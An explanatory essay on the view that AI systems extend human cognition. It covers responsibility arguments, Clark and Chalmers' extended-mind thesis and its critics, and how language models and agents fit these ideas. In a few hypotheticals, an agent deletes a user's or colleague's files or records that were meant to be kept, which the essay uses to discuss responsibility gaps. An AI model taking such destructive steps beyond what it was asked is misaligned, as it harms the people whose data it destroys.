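# AI Systems as Extensions of Human Cognition: Responsibility, Care and Safety

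## What it means to call AI an extension of human thinking

Some philosophers, engineers and companies hold that artificial intelligence (AI) is an extension of human thinking. On this view, a chatbot extends human thought, much as writing and arithmetic did, rather than being a separate mind, so humans are responsible for what it does. Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Harald Wiltsche, a philosopher at Linköping University in Sweden, present this view in Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* (2026). They call AI "a genuine extension of human intelligence" and say that humans remain responsible for it precisely because it is one. They write that the people who build a system are responsible for its behaviour and cannot delegate that responsibility to the model or share it with the model. They offer this view as an alternative both to seeing an early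 human-like mind in current systems and to dismissing those systems as sophisticated autocomplete.

Put as an argument, the view has three steps:

1. AI systems are extensions of human cognition, that is, of human thinking in the broad sense that includes memory, perception and reasoning.
2. Humans answer for what their extensions do.
3. So humans answer for what AI systems do.

Archer and Wiltsche reach the conclusion through a theory of language rather than through these steps. The bare version is still useful because it shows where the argument could fail. Step 3 follows only if "extension" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2, but people who call AI an extension of human thinking mean at least three different things by it.

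### Language models and agents

Most of the systems in dispute contain a language model. Developers train this program on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. On its own, a language model only produces text. A person types a question, gets an answer, and decides what to do with it.

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as an email account or a file system, so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this construction as a "wrapper", which sends a request to the language model and receives text together with instructions for using a tool. The wrapper approves or rejects these, checks the tool's results, and continues from there. That paper uses "agent"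 for the wrapper alone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files, uses the word in the more common sense, for the whole system that plans and acts over many rounds. Such a system's autonomy is the degree to which it chooses its own steps and intermediate goals without human direction.

### Three claims under one name

Taken literally, step 1 is the part-of-the-mind claim, the claim that an AI system can work so closely with a person's thinking that it is part of that person's mind. The idea comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that even a notebook could be part of someone's mind. Hernández-Orallo and Vold applied it to AI in *AI Extenders* (2019), and one of their examples is translation. Someone who knows a little of both languages regularly works with a translation program. She gives it the easy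 sentences, keeps the ones she expects it to get wrong, and corrects its work as she goes. Together they translate much better than either could alone, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold would count the program among her cognitive resources. By contrast, someone who sends off a whole novel and gets back a translation has only delegated a task.

The human-origin claim is that AI extends or reflects humanity because its makers build it from human language, knowledge and creative work. When a chatbot drafts a letter of condolence, for example, the tact in the draft comes from the many people who have written such letters. Archer and Wiltsche argue mainly from this claim. In a popular version of their argument, *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, they say that AI really is intelligent, though not in the way humans are. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025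 note on AI, shares the premise but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. According to the note, AI is not an artificial form of human intelligence because it is a product of that intelligence, and it can perform tasks but cannot think. The human-origin claim evidently leaves open whether AI has any intelligence of its own.

The instrument claim, probably the most familiar of the three, is that an AI system is a tool that carries out the purposes of the people who make and use it. Green (2026), in *AI is our most powerful tool*, defends it from his experience as an engineer in the 1970s, when electronic calculators made the slide rule obsolete. A calculator could not decide which bridge to build or whether the design was safe. If an engineer entered the wrong figures, the calculation was correct but the answer was wrong, and the engineer was responsible for it. Green grants that AI is far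 more sophisticated but thinks the principle has not changed. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) states more carefully that developers or users determine a machine's purpose "in principle". The qualification matters because a machine can serve a purpose that someone gave it by means that nobody chose.

In practice, one of these claims can be true of a system when others are not. A careful person can use a language model as an instrument without making it part of her mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that Clark and Chalmers required, among other things, that a person automatically accept what the device supplies, and that automatic acceptance is the main way in which teams of people and AI go wrong. Someone who checks the output is only consulting the model. A program that learned chess only by playing against itself owes almost nothing to human writing, yet its owner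 can use it as a tool. An agent that deletes files its owner wanted to keep has the same human origins as the condolence letter, but the deletion serves no purpose of the owner's, and very likely none of the developer's. Hernández-Orallo and Vold even allow natural objects to extend cognition, such as the sun, which helps people find their way although nobody built it from human language or for any purpose.

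Step 2 is much more plausible on some of these readings than on others. People are almost self-evidently responsible for what they do with their tools, at least while the tools do what they intend. They are also mostly responsible for the workings of their own minds, with exceptions such as seizures and delirium. Human origin gives the weakest support. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* says in a footnote that a cloned human being is an autonomous agent and not the responsibility of the original, and a clone derives more from its original than any language model derives from the people whose sentences went into it. An argument from origin to responsibility needs a further reason, for instance that a company built this particular system and chose to release it.

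Who should answer for an AI system's conduct also depends on the reading. If the system is part of a user's mind, the user is the natural person to answer for it. If it is an instrument, the answer depends on whose purposes it was carrying out. If it is an outgrowth of human language, responsibility seems to fall on humanity at large, which in practice means that no one is held responsible.

### What it is to answer for something

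Being morally responsible for an act means being a fitting target of praise or blame for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually require enough control over the act and enough awareness of what one is doing. In its example of the awareness condition, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. He may lose it if his ignorance is his own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. Philosophers disagree over how much awareness responsibility requires. Some think John must have foreseen an injury of just this kind, and others think a general belief that someone might get hurt is enough.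 Many accounts require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

Someone who asks an agent to tidy a shared mailbox, and finds that it has erased a colleague's records, is in a position rather like John's. It matters whether she knew the agent could delete messages and whether she skipped the warning. But John's button did one fixed thing, whereas the agent selected the steps, so her control is in doubt as well as her knowledge. If the developers did not foresee the deletion either, it may seem that no person meets both conditions. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. If the three-step argument were sound, it would rule out such gaps, which is a strong conclusion to draw from calling AI an "extension".

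Setting a process going does not by itself make a person morally responsible for its outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causing an outcome from being morally responsible for it. A person who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch may not deserve blame if there was no reason to expect one. The entry also sets aside another common use of "responsibility", to mean an obligation, as when people say that one country has a moral responsibility to assist another. Archer and Wiltsche's conclusion, that humans remain responsible for how AI is "understood, governed, and used", fits this use at least as well as the one about blame. A reader could agree that people ought to govern AI well and still doubt that there is always a person who deserves blame when an AI system causes harm.

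Most people hold that animals and very young children can cause harm but lack the capacities that moral responsibility requires. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* applies a similar standard to machines, under which an artificial agent that does not meet the conditions for responsibility cannot count as responsible. *Agents of Chaos* uses "responsibility" only for the accountability of people and institutions, and makes no claims about whether its agents have moral agency or inner experience.

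Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can exist without moral blame. A manufacturer may owe damages for a defective product even though it took every reasonable precaution. People can also be to blame without being liable, as with most broken promises between friends. A legislature could therefore make step 3 true in law by deciding who pays, without settling whether anybody did wrong.

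An account of AI as an extension of human thinking also has to specify which humans it means. Developers build a model, deployers use it in a product or organisation, and users give it instructions. When a hospital buys a system for reading scans, the company that built the system is the developer, the hospital is the deployer and the radiologist is a user. The European Union's AI Act makes similar but not identical distinctions. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is a person or body using a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional, so someone planning a holiday with a chatbot is not a deployer. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* proposes a different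 division. It gives the agent, as a stand-in for its designer's intentions, "ultimate responsibility" for shielding the user from harm, and gives the user "final responsibility" for having chosen to use the system. These terms are so similar that it is hard to tell who should pay when something goes wrong.

### Augmentation and automation in the 1960s

The ambition to extend human thinking with computers developed alongside the ambition to build machines that think on their own. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, defined the field as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold take this to mean machines that work with little or no human help. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted a partnership in which person and computer continually shape what the other does next. The person would set the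 goals and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work in between. When he tracked his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, imagined an architect who tries out a building on a screen while a computer "clerk" works out the views, the excavation and the early-morning glare from the windows. He saw such machines as an addition to the language, methods, training and physical tools with which people already extended their abilities. Both men were forerunners of the view that AI extends human thinking, but Licklider would have had reservations about the word "extension". He contrasted his partnership with "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from another writer, in which the machine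 merely extends the arm or the eye. He also expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", and was willing to concede that machines alone would do the leading intellectual work in the distant future.

### The appeal of the view, and the objections to it

Much of the view's appeal is that it keeps people accountable. Green objects to talk of AI as an independent power to which humanity is about to surrender, and he replies that AI cannot sign an engineer's plans or face the grieving families if the structure fails. The view also calms fears of machine minds. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, reports that the Vatican's note aims to temper both hopes and fears about human-level AI. Archer goes further, writing on his Microsoft profile page that because AI presupposes human intelligence, it is not beyond our understanding or control. That conclusion does not follow, since financial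 markets also presuppose human intelligence, and the people who trade in them regularly fail to understand or control them.

Companies that sell AI have an interest in describing it as governable, and Archer and Wiltsche note that their own account fits what business customers want. But they place responsibility on the builders, which a company trying to avoid blame would not choose. Some users have a different reason to like the claim that AI is part of the mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that when a system has become part of how someone reasons, or even just a scaffold for it, new restrictions on the system interfere with that person's thinking and need a correspondingly strong justification. This argument uses the idea of extension to make companies answer to users for changing the product, and says little about who is responsible for the product's mistakes.

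Critics worry that calling AI an extension of human thinking hides how much it does on its own. *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI is an agent and not merely a tool. *When AI decides* (The News, 2026) quotes his comparison, in which a person decides whether a knife cuts salad or kills someone, while AI is a knife that can make that decision by itself. The comparison assumes much of what is in dispute, since it is unclear whether a system that selects its own steps "decides" in the sense that matters for murder. But Harari's objection to calling AI an instrument requires only that the system do things no person selected, and AI agents already do such things.

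An objection from the other side is that calling AI a tool hides the companies behind it. *AI is not "just a tool"* (Brett Codes, September 2026), a post on a software blog, complains that developers use the phrase to excuse their reliance on dangerous products from irresponsible firms. A power drill may be close to just a tool, but a coding assistant is a product that customers pay for, and the model behind it will be retired on a schedule they don't control. The post is a polemic, but Hernández-Orallo and Vold, who are sympathetic to the idea of extension, raised a related concern in 2019. If people see a human as extended by a tool and still in control, they will plausibly hold that person responsible, which may dilute the responsibility of the AI's developer.

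## When a device counts as part of a person's mind

Philosophers were debating whether a device can be part of its user's mind long before chatbots existed. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts from the video game Tetris, whose players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her head or press a button to turn it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's estimate that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape would fit at all, so turning it on the screen is part of how they think about the shape. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. If turning a shape with the implant counts as thinking, they see no good reason to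 deny that turning it with the button does too.

Philosophers call the general rule behind this the parity principle. Suppose a person is working on a task, and some part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in her head. Then that part of the world is part of her thinking during that time.

An opponent who feels sure that pressing a button is not thinking can use the comparison to conclude that the implant isn't thinking either, since it does the same job. Parity requires the same verdict on both, but the Tetris case doesn't settle which verdict that should be. Clark and Chalmers also admit that a reader might accept everything they say about problem-solving and still hold that beliefs, the subject of their best-known example, are entirely in the brain.

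### Otto's notebook

In a thought experiment by Clark and Chalmers, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down what he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the museum's address in his notebook, and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, like Inga, already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and that this belief was partly in his notebook.

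The argument needs four premises. Inga had her belief even while she was thinking of something else. Stored information counts as a belief because of its role in guiding what a person thinks and does. The notebook entry has that role in Otto's life. And the mere fact that the entry is outside his body is no reason to treat it differently.

The claim about Inga is hard to deny, because if only conscious thoughts were beliefs, people would lose nearly all their beliefs whenever they fell asleep. Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's experiences may depend on the brain alone, and they do not say that consciousness extends into notebooks.

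The argument depends more on the premise about roles. This premise is a form of functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of what it does, not what it is made of. Some critics reject the premise, and therefore the argument, because they think belief also requires a certain kind of underlying process.

Others doubt that the notebook entry plays the role of a belief. On their account, Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and he forms a belief about where the museum is when he looks it up. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and says it is still the most common response. He answers that one could describe Inga the same way, as believing only that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. Nobody describes her that way, because she uses her memory without having any beliefs about it,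 and Otto has come to use his notebook just as unreflectively. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the difference in the notebooks explains why the two men act differently. But a wrong street sign would also send people to the wrong street, and no one thinks the sign is part of their minds, so the example depends on Otto's settled relationship with his notebook.

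Clark and Chalmers ask opponents who draw the line at the skin to name a deeper difference between Otto and Inga, and they answer each candidate in turn. Otto could lose his notebook, but a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't consult his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps. He has to read his entries with his eyes, but the cyborg in the film *The Terminator* sees his memories displayed in front of him, and they are still memories. Each answer is fair on its own, but there are many differences, and Clark later conceded that information stored in public space probably never works in quite the same way as information in the brain. He and Chalmers settle for a coarse standard, which requires only that a person typically trusts the information and that it guides her reasoning and choices in roughly the usual ways. Whether Otto believes anything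 about the museum depends largely on whether such a coarse standard is acceptable, and Clark says he does not know how to argue further with someone who thinks it isn't.

### Trust and glue

Not everything that a person looks up becomes part of her mind. Clark and Chalmers say that a guidebook Otto consulted once would be a much weaker case, and they list four features that make the notebook a strong one:

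- Constancy: when the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- Access: he can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- Endorsement: he automatically accepts what he reads there.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

These became known as the "trust and glue" conditions. Clark and Chalmers were unsure about past endorsement, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, and Clark's later list leaves it out. Clark thinks a brain implant meets the remaining three conditions but a book in his home library does not. Using Google on a phone also fails, because people do not automatically accept what they find. Other people rarely meet the conditions, but Clark and Chalmers suggest that one partner in an unusually interdependent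 couple might serve the other as the notebook serves Otto, and that a waiter might hold some of a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals.

The conditions describe a relationship between a person and a thing, so the relationship can end. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that notebooks and maps exist in a shared space where other people can deceive and sabotage, whereas the parts of a brain evolved to cooperate. People therefore check outside information in ways that they do not check their own memories. Clark turned this into a further test, in which a source is more like an inner one the less a person guards against it. If Otto noticed someone tampering with his notebook and grew cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. The same would happen if his suspicion were mistaken.

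### Coupled to a mind, or part of it

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke. They ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answer on Clark's behalf that it was coupled to the mathematician. They argue that an object does not become part of a thinker's mind just by interacting closely with the thinker. A violinist's bow follows every movement of her arm without being part of the arm. Philosophers call the mistake of inferring that a coupled object is part of the mind the coupling-constitution fallacy.

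The Otto argument can avoid this fallacy. Coupling only puts the notebook entry in a position to guide Otto's behaviour, and the entry is part of a belief because it then does so. The notebook alone doesn't think, as Clark says, but neither does a single neuron. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams, Aizawa's co-author) and Maher also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy. But they hold that thinking spreads across a coupled system only if the system works with meanings and, as a whole, takes responsibility for what it does with them. Clark and Chalmers are more open to the charge where they argue that removing the outer component lowers a person's competence just as removing part of her brain would. Switching off the lamp also ends a person's ability to read, though the lamp was not part of her mind.

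With the charge of fallacy set aside, the two sides still disagree about what makes a process mental. In *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, Adams and Aizawa grant that minds could in principle extend beyond the skull, and they do not think this possibility is what makes the idea controversial. They deny that human minds actually extend this way. One reason they give is that ink on paper means "53rd Street" only by convention, while brain states have their meaning without it. Clark replies that people can reason by picturing overlapping circles, whose meaning is also conventional, and that this is plainly thinking. Adams and Aizawa concede that it is unclear how much of each mental process must have meaning that does not depend on convention.

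Adams and Aizawa's other reason is scientific. Human memory shows regular patterns. For example, people recall the first and last items of a list best, and they group items into chunks. Adams and Aizawa doubt that any interesting laws cover people together with photo albums, notepads and palm pilots. Clark answers that the processes inside the head may be just as mixed, and that geochemistry flourishes although geology and chemistry use different methods. He also says that no one can settle by reasoning alone whether a science of extended minds is possible. That is fair, but his side does not yet have such a science.

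Robert Rupert describes the same facts differently. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), he argues against extended cognition, which he takes to be the claim that mental states literally contain things in the environment, as wholes contain their parts. On his alternative, known as embedded cognition, thinking stays inside the body but depends heavily on outside aids. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, describe this as the difference between causing and constituting. Otto's notebook either influences his memory or is part of it. Both views predict that Otto will reach the museum with his notebook and get lost without it, so watching him will not decide between them. Rupert's view is more cautious and has few drawbacks. Clark and Chalmers reply that it adds a step about looking in the notebook to every explanation of what Otto does,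 but most people would accept the extra step because Otto does look in his notebook.

Later defenders of extended minds stopped relying on the resemblance between Otto's notebook and biological memory. They argue that an outer part can belong to a mind because it does something the brain does badly. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Wilson and Clark on processes whose inner and outer contributions are "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". A page of long multiplication works nothing like a memory, and it is useful for that reason. This argument answers the objection that notebooks show none of the quirks of human recall. It would also mean that a language model need not resemble a brain. But an embedded aid can complement the brain just as well as a part of the mind can, so the distinction between them has to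 rest on integration. Theorists have proposed several measures of integration, including how reliable a tool is, how far the person and the tool have adapted to each other, and how little the user notices it. These are matters of degree, and they don't determine the point at which an aid becomes part of the mind.

### How far the mind would spread

Critics object that if a notebook can be part of a mind, then so can the telephone directory and the whole internet, a problem they call cognitive bloat. Clark has always wanted to avoid that conclusion, and once wrote that buying the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and storing it in his garage would not mean he knew everything in it. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of their conditions, except perhaps for someone "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". Many people are closer to that description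 now than they were in 1998.

Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, considers whether something can be too far away to be part of a person's mind. If Otto replaces his notebook with a phone, his entries might be stored in a database on the other side of the planet, which seems an odd place for his beliefs. Smart asks the reader to imagine that surgeons have moved a person's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, to the other side of the planet and connected it to the rest of her brain through the internet. If she still remembers things as she did before, it seems arbitrary to say that the hippocampus is no longer part of her mind. So distance alone should not exclude the database from Otto's.

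Requiring past endorsement would set a firmer limit. Otto wrote his entries himself, whereas someone who can ask her phone when Darwin was born has never accepted the date before, so on this condition she did not already know it. Rupert pressed a dilemma about this condition. If it stays, an act of acceptance in Otto's head matters most, and the notebook looks more like an aid to his mind than a part of it. If it goes, any trusted and handy source gives its user a vast stock of beliefs about things she has never considered. Clark's three-part list drops the condition and relies on automatic endorsement to exclude the internet. Much therefore depends on automatic endorsement, which is also the condition that causes the most trouble for AI.

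### A language model under the same conditions

A language model on a phone is about as portable as Otto's notebook. But Smart points out that the notebook contains Otto's entries, while the phone only gives access to information kept elsewhere. When the connection fails, a user may have the phone in her hand and still be unable to reach the information. Short interruptions matter no more than Otto being without his notebook while he showers. Constancy also requires that the person typically use the device, which some users do more than others. Otto always looks in his notebook before saying he doesn't know something, so someone who often says "I don't know" without consulting her chatbot is not treating it as her memory.

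Access has become much easier. In 2017 Smart complained that the relevant fact on an ordinary web page is hard to find among other material. He thought spoken assistants such as Apple's Siri, which told him Darwin's date of birth directly, were more promising. Language models now answer most questions that way. But a model composes its answer when someone asks, so the same question may get different answers on different days. Otto's notebook already contained "53rd Street" before he opened it. It is hard to say what a user already believed if the answer did not yet exist and might have been different. Defenders can reply that human memory also reconstructs what it retrieves, as Clark stresses, but Inga would still give the same address from one day to the next.

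Nor has the user endorsed the answers in the past, apart from anything that she told the model herself.

The remaining condition is automatic endorsement. In Clark's version, a person should not usually scrutinise the information critically, as she would another person's opinion, and should trust it about as much as a clear memory. A language model's answer reads much like another person's opinion, and there are good reasons to scrutinise it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites work from 2024 in which models' confidence ratings for their own answers were mostly 80 to 100 per cent, whether or not the answers were right. A wrong answer may also look just like a right one, whereas Otto can see when he has smudged an entry. A careful user therefore scrutinises the model's answers, so she is only consulting it, not using it as part of her mind.

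The condition concerns whether a person in fact trusts a source, not whether she should. Strangely, then, a chatbot might be part of a user's mind if she believes whatever it tells her, but not if she is careful about what she believes. Few people who recommend AI as an extension of human thinking are recommending such uncritical trust.

The problem is less severe if the condition allows some checking. Smart reports an objection by the philosopher Kourken Michaelian that people do not automatically endorse their own memories either, since the brain assesses what it retrieves and sometimes rejects it. Clark replied that the same automatic, unconscious checks may apply to Otto's notebook, provided that Otto does not deliberately scrutinize it. A user could therefore briefly doubt an odd answer and still meet the condition, but she could not routinely confirm answers with a second source. Yet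 a careful person does this when much depends on the answer, because a model sometimes gives wrong answers in a confident tone. Smart adds that whether people really examine what they read online is a question for experiments rather than philosophical argument.

People can reasonably trust a pocket calculator without checking it. If a model became that reliable for some range of questions, a careful user could reasonably stop checking its answers to them, and the model would meet the condition over that range. The endorsement problem therefore depends on how often models are wrong and how well users can tell when they are, and it could shrink as models improve. But it would return for any user who learned that someone had tampered with the model, just as Otto's notebook stops counting as part of his mind once he grows suspicious of it.

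Clark has become more welcoming. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), published in *Nature Communications*, he argues that it is basic human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that fluidly take in non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people think about the threats and promises of AI. This is persuasive as a general description of humans, who count on their fingers and write things down. But it does not establish which resources count as parts of a mind, and it is compatible with the view that a particular chatbot, like Google on a phone, is still not part of one.

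Clark also worked with Paul Smart and Robert Clowes on *ChatGPT, extended*, which describes Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about the extended mind. They used retrieval-augmented generation rather than retraining a language model on Clark's writings. In this technique, a program fetches relevant passages from a separate store and gives them to the model along with the question. The store works as an external memory, and they ask whether Digital Andy is itself an extended system. In that comparison, the model takes the place of Otto's brain, the store takes the place of his notebook, and no human user needs to be involved. The close resemblance suggests that engineers have reached a design that philosophers had described. But the comparison concerns what counts as part of the machine, and a person who asks Digital Andy a question still has to decide whether to believe the answer.

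### Suggestions that a person makes her own

Much of what people do with language models is closer to playing Tetris than to consulting Otto's notebook, which stores beliefs. Someone drafting a letter with a model's help is trying out wordings on the screen, as the player tries out rotations, rather than looking for facts to believe. She can reject a wording without distrusting its source, so endorsement may be the wrong test for this kind of activity. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* likewise prefers Hernández-Orallo and Vold's idea of an AI extender, which does not require automatic endorsement.

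Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, try to describe what happens instead. In their example, a conference speaker says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too... and cannot find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish her sentence. The opinion was hers, and the word was the one she wanted. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the corresponding process with an AI system "midtended" cognition, a word they coined for something between intending and extending. It occurs when the system's contributions become a constitutive part of how a person deliberately makes something, while she keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result.

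They think this goes beyond the extended mind as Clark and Chalmers described it. A notebook stays as its owner left it, and clay only responds to the potter's hands, but a generative system predicts what the person is about to do and acts first. They compare the process to jazz musicians improvising together and consider it closer to social life than to using a notebook, although they do not regard the systems as genuine agents.

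The idea fits the experience of writing with a good suggestion tool, and it allows for the careful user, who can weigh a suggestion and still make it her own. But Adams and Aizawa could ask why adopting a suggestion should turn something the system produced into part of the person's thinking. The colleague who said "abstruse" influenced the sentence, but it doesn't follow that his remark was part of the speaker's thinking. People can also adopt suggestions for poor reasons. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo include trust, laziness and the fear that one's own standards are lower than the machine's among the reasons. Nor does a sense of authorship reliably show that the work is the person's own. They describe a smart tennis racket that adjusts a player's strokes as she makes them, so she may feel completely in control while the racket is redirecting her shots.

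### Autocomplete, a personal assistant and a single question

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo propose two scales for comparing such cases. Depth is how finely the person's and the machine's contributions are mixed. It runs from finished products at the shallow end through sentences, words and letters to, eventually, brain signals. Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything a person has written and read.

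Autocomplete is narrow in many versions but fairly deep. It proposes the next word or line of code unprompted, while the person is still composing, and she can usually judge the proposal at once because she already has some idea of what she was going to write. Autocomplete is the closest match to the Tetris button, and a reader who accepts Clark and Chalmers' conclusion about the button has little reason to reject it here. However, autocomplete gives her no new standing beliefs. A programmer saves time by accepting a line she could have written herself, but if she accepts one she does not understand, the program now contains something that was never part of her thinking.

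A personal assistant with a long memory can be very wide, since it may store its user's appointments, her correspondence and how she likes to phrase things. But most exchanges with it consist of whole questions and whole answers, which Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo classify as conversation, more like talking to an old friend than like remembering. It helps to consider the assistant's store separately from the model that reads it. Suppose that she told the assistant her sister's new address, always asks it for addresses, and accepts what it says. That entry meets all four of the original conditions, including the disputed one, so if Otto's notebook holds his beliefs, the assistant's store holds some of hers. The assistant's opinion about her sister's tax affairs is not something she endorsed in the past, so it meets only one of the two endorsement conditions if she accepts it automatically,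 and neither if she is careful. Even the address has a weaker claim to be a belief than an entry in Otto's notebook, because the model may misreport what the store contains.

Asking a chatbot a single question is like Otto consulting the guidebook once. If someone asks what year a bridge opened and believes the answer, she has learned the date as she might have from a librarian, and the belief is now in her own memory. The chatbot need not have been part of her mind for her to learn it, and she would have been wrong to say beforehand that she knew the date. Even if she trusted the answer completely, the chatbot would not count as part of her mind, because she has no settled habit of relying on it for such things.

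## Extension, delegation and independent action

Otto trusts his notebook without checking it. A user who checks a language model's answers treats it differently, but she may still be using it as what Hernández-Orallo and Vold call a cognitive extender. They define an extender as a physical or virtual element outside the person that is coupled to her in a way that enables or improves her thinking, and whose benefit disappears entirely when it is absent. Coupling means that the person and the device interact steadily, each continually shaping what the other does next. This is a version of the part-of-the-mind claim that is easier to satisfy because it does not require automatic endorsement.

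The definition leaves out anything that works inside the head, such as a drug that sharpens attention or a learned rule of thumb. It also allows for a person to become worse at a task without the tool than she was before she had it, as may happen to someone who has navigated by phone for years.

### Four ways to use a translation program

Hernández-Orallo and Vold use a short notation for the relations between a person, A, and a system, E:

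- A[E]: E extends A. The thinking is still A's, and what matters is how well she does with E's help.
- A+E: A and E collaborate, and what matters is what the two can do together.
- A←E: E replaces A, or overrides her.

In a fourth case, A has learned E's method and no longer needs E.

Suppose an editor who knows some Portuguese wants an English version of a Portuguese novel. If she uploads the whole book to a translation program and accepts the output as it is, the program has translated in her place (A←E), and the result can be no better than what the program can produce alone. If she studies the output, learns how to translate a construction she has always got wrong, and later translates it that way herself, she has learned the method. If she works through the book with the program, sentence by sentence, the program extends her (A[E]).

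Hernández-Orallo and Vold give no translation example for A+E, but one would be the program and the translator each translating half the chapters and then combining their drafts. The finished book could be better than either would have managed alone, but she would be translating just as she always did, whereas in the extended case she has reorganised the whole task around what the program does well.

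Most of these cases have the same result when the program is taken away. The editor who uploads whole novels and the one who works with the program sentence by sentence both lose its benefit when it goes offline. Only the editor who has learned its method keeps any of that benefit. Extension therefore differs from delegation in coupling, and from collaboration in autonomy, which the definition leaves out.

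### Why autonomy matters

Hernández-Orallo and Vold write that the program's lack of autonomy "is crucial to see this as an extension rather than a collaboration". They do not argue for this at length, but their description of the translator suggests a reason. She controls the program and integrates what it does into her own solution, so she alone directs the work. A system that decided for itself what to work on would also be directing it. They also conclude that what A[E] creates should belong to A alone, whereas the products of A+E are shared.

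One of Hernández-Orallo and Vold's own examples is a problem for the condition. They allow that a parent can extend a child's thinking, and parents have as much autonomy as anyone. The condition makes more sense if it concerns the autonomy a helper exercises in the task, not the autonomy it is capable of. A parent who supplies the word a child is looking for is following the child's lead, though free to do otherwise. A parent who takes over and tells the story is no longer extending the child's thinking. Hernández-Orallo and Vold do not put it this way, but this reading is useful for AI because a very capable system could still extend a person while she directs it, and stop doing so when she leaves it to work alone.

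Some critics would remove collaboration from the list. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that calling people and machines collaborators treats them as equals. She cites the view that collaborators must have similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action or moral responsibility, and concludes that AI is a tool. Her objection to the word is reasonable, but A+E describes a division of labour, which doesn't require equals. Calling every system a tool also wouldn't remove the difference between a program that waits for each command and one that works overnight without further instructions.

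### From the calculator to the overnight agent

A pocket calculator is about as clear a case of an extender as there is. It does long division without help, but it starts only when someone presses a key and stops when it has the answer. An accountant using one to work through a column of figures chooses every operation, and she has only had to learn the buttons.

A navigation app chooses more, since it selects the entire route to the driver's destination. She still makes every turn herself, and if she ignores an instruction, the app works out a new route from wherever she has gone. The app is still an extender because the interaction is steady and she can overrule it at any junction. An extender can evidently select some of the steps.

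A writing assistant can be used for extension or delegation. It extends the writer when it proposes the next few words and she accepts or rejects them, but she has delegated the writing if she asks for a complete letter and sends it without reading it.

A supervised coding agent divides the work in roughly the opposite way to the navigation app. The person does most of the planning, and the agent carries out the plan. The AI company Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A typical session had about four rounds, and each instruction led to around ten actions by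 the agent, sometimes more than a hundred. The percentages are rough because a language model classified the decisions, and the study excluded sessions that run without a person present.

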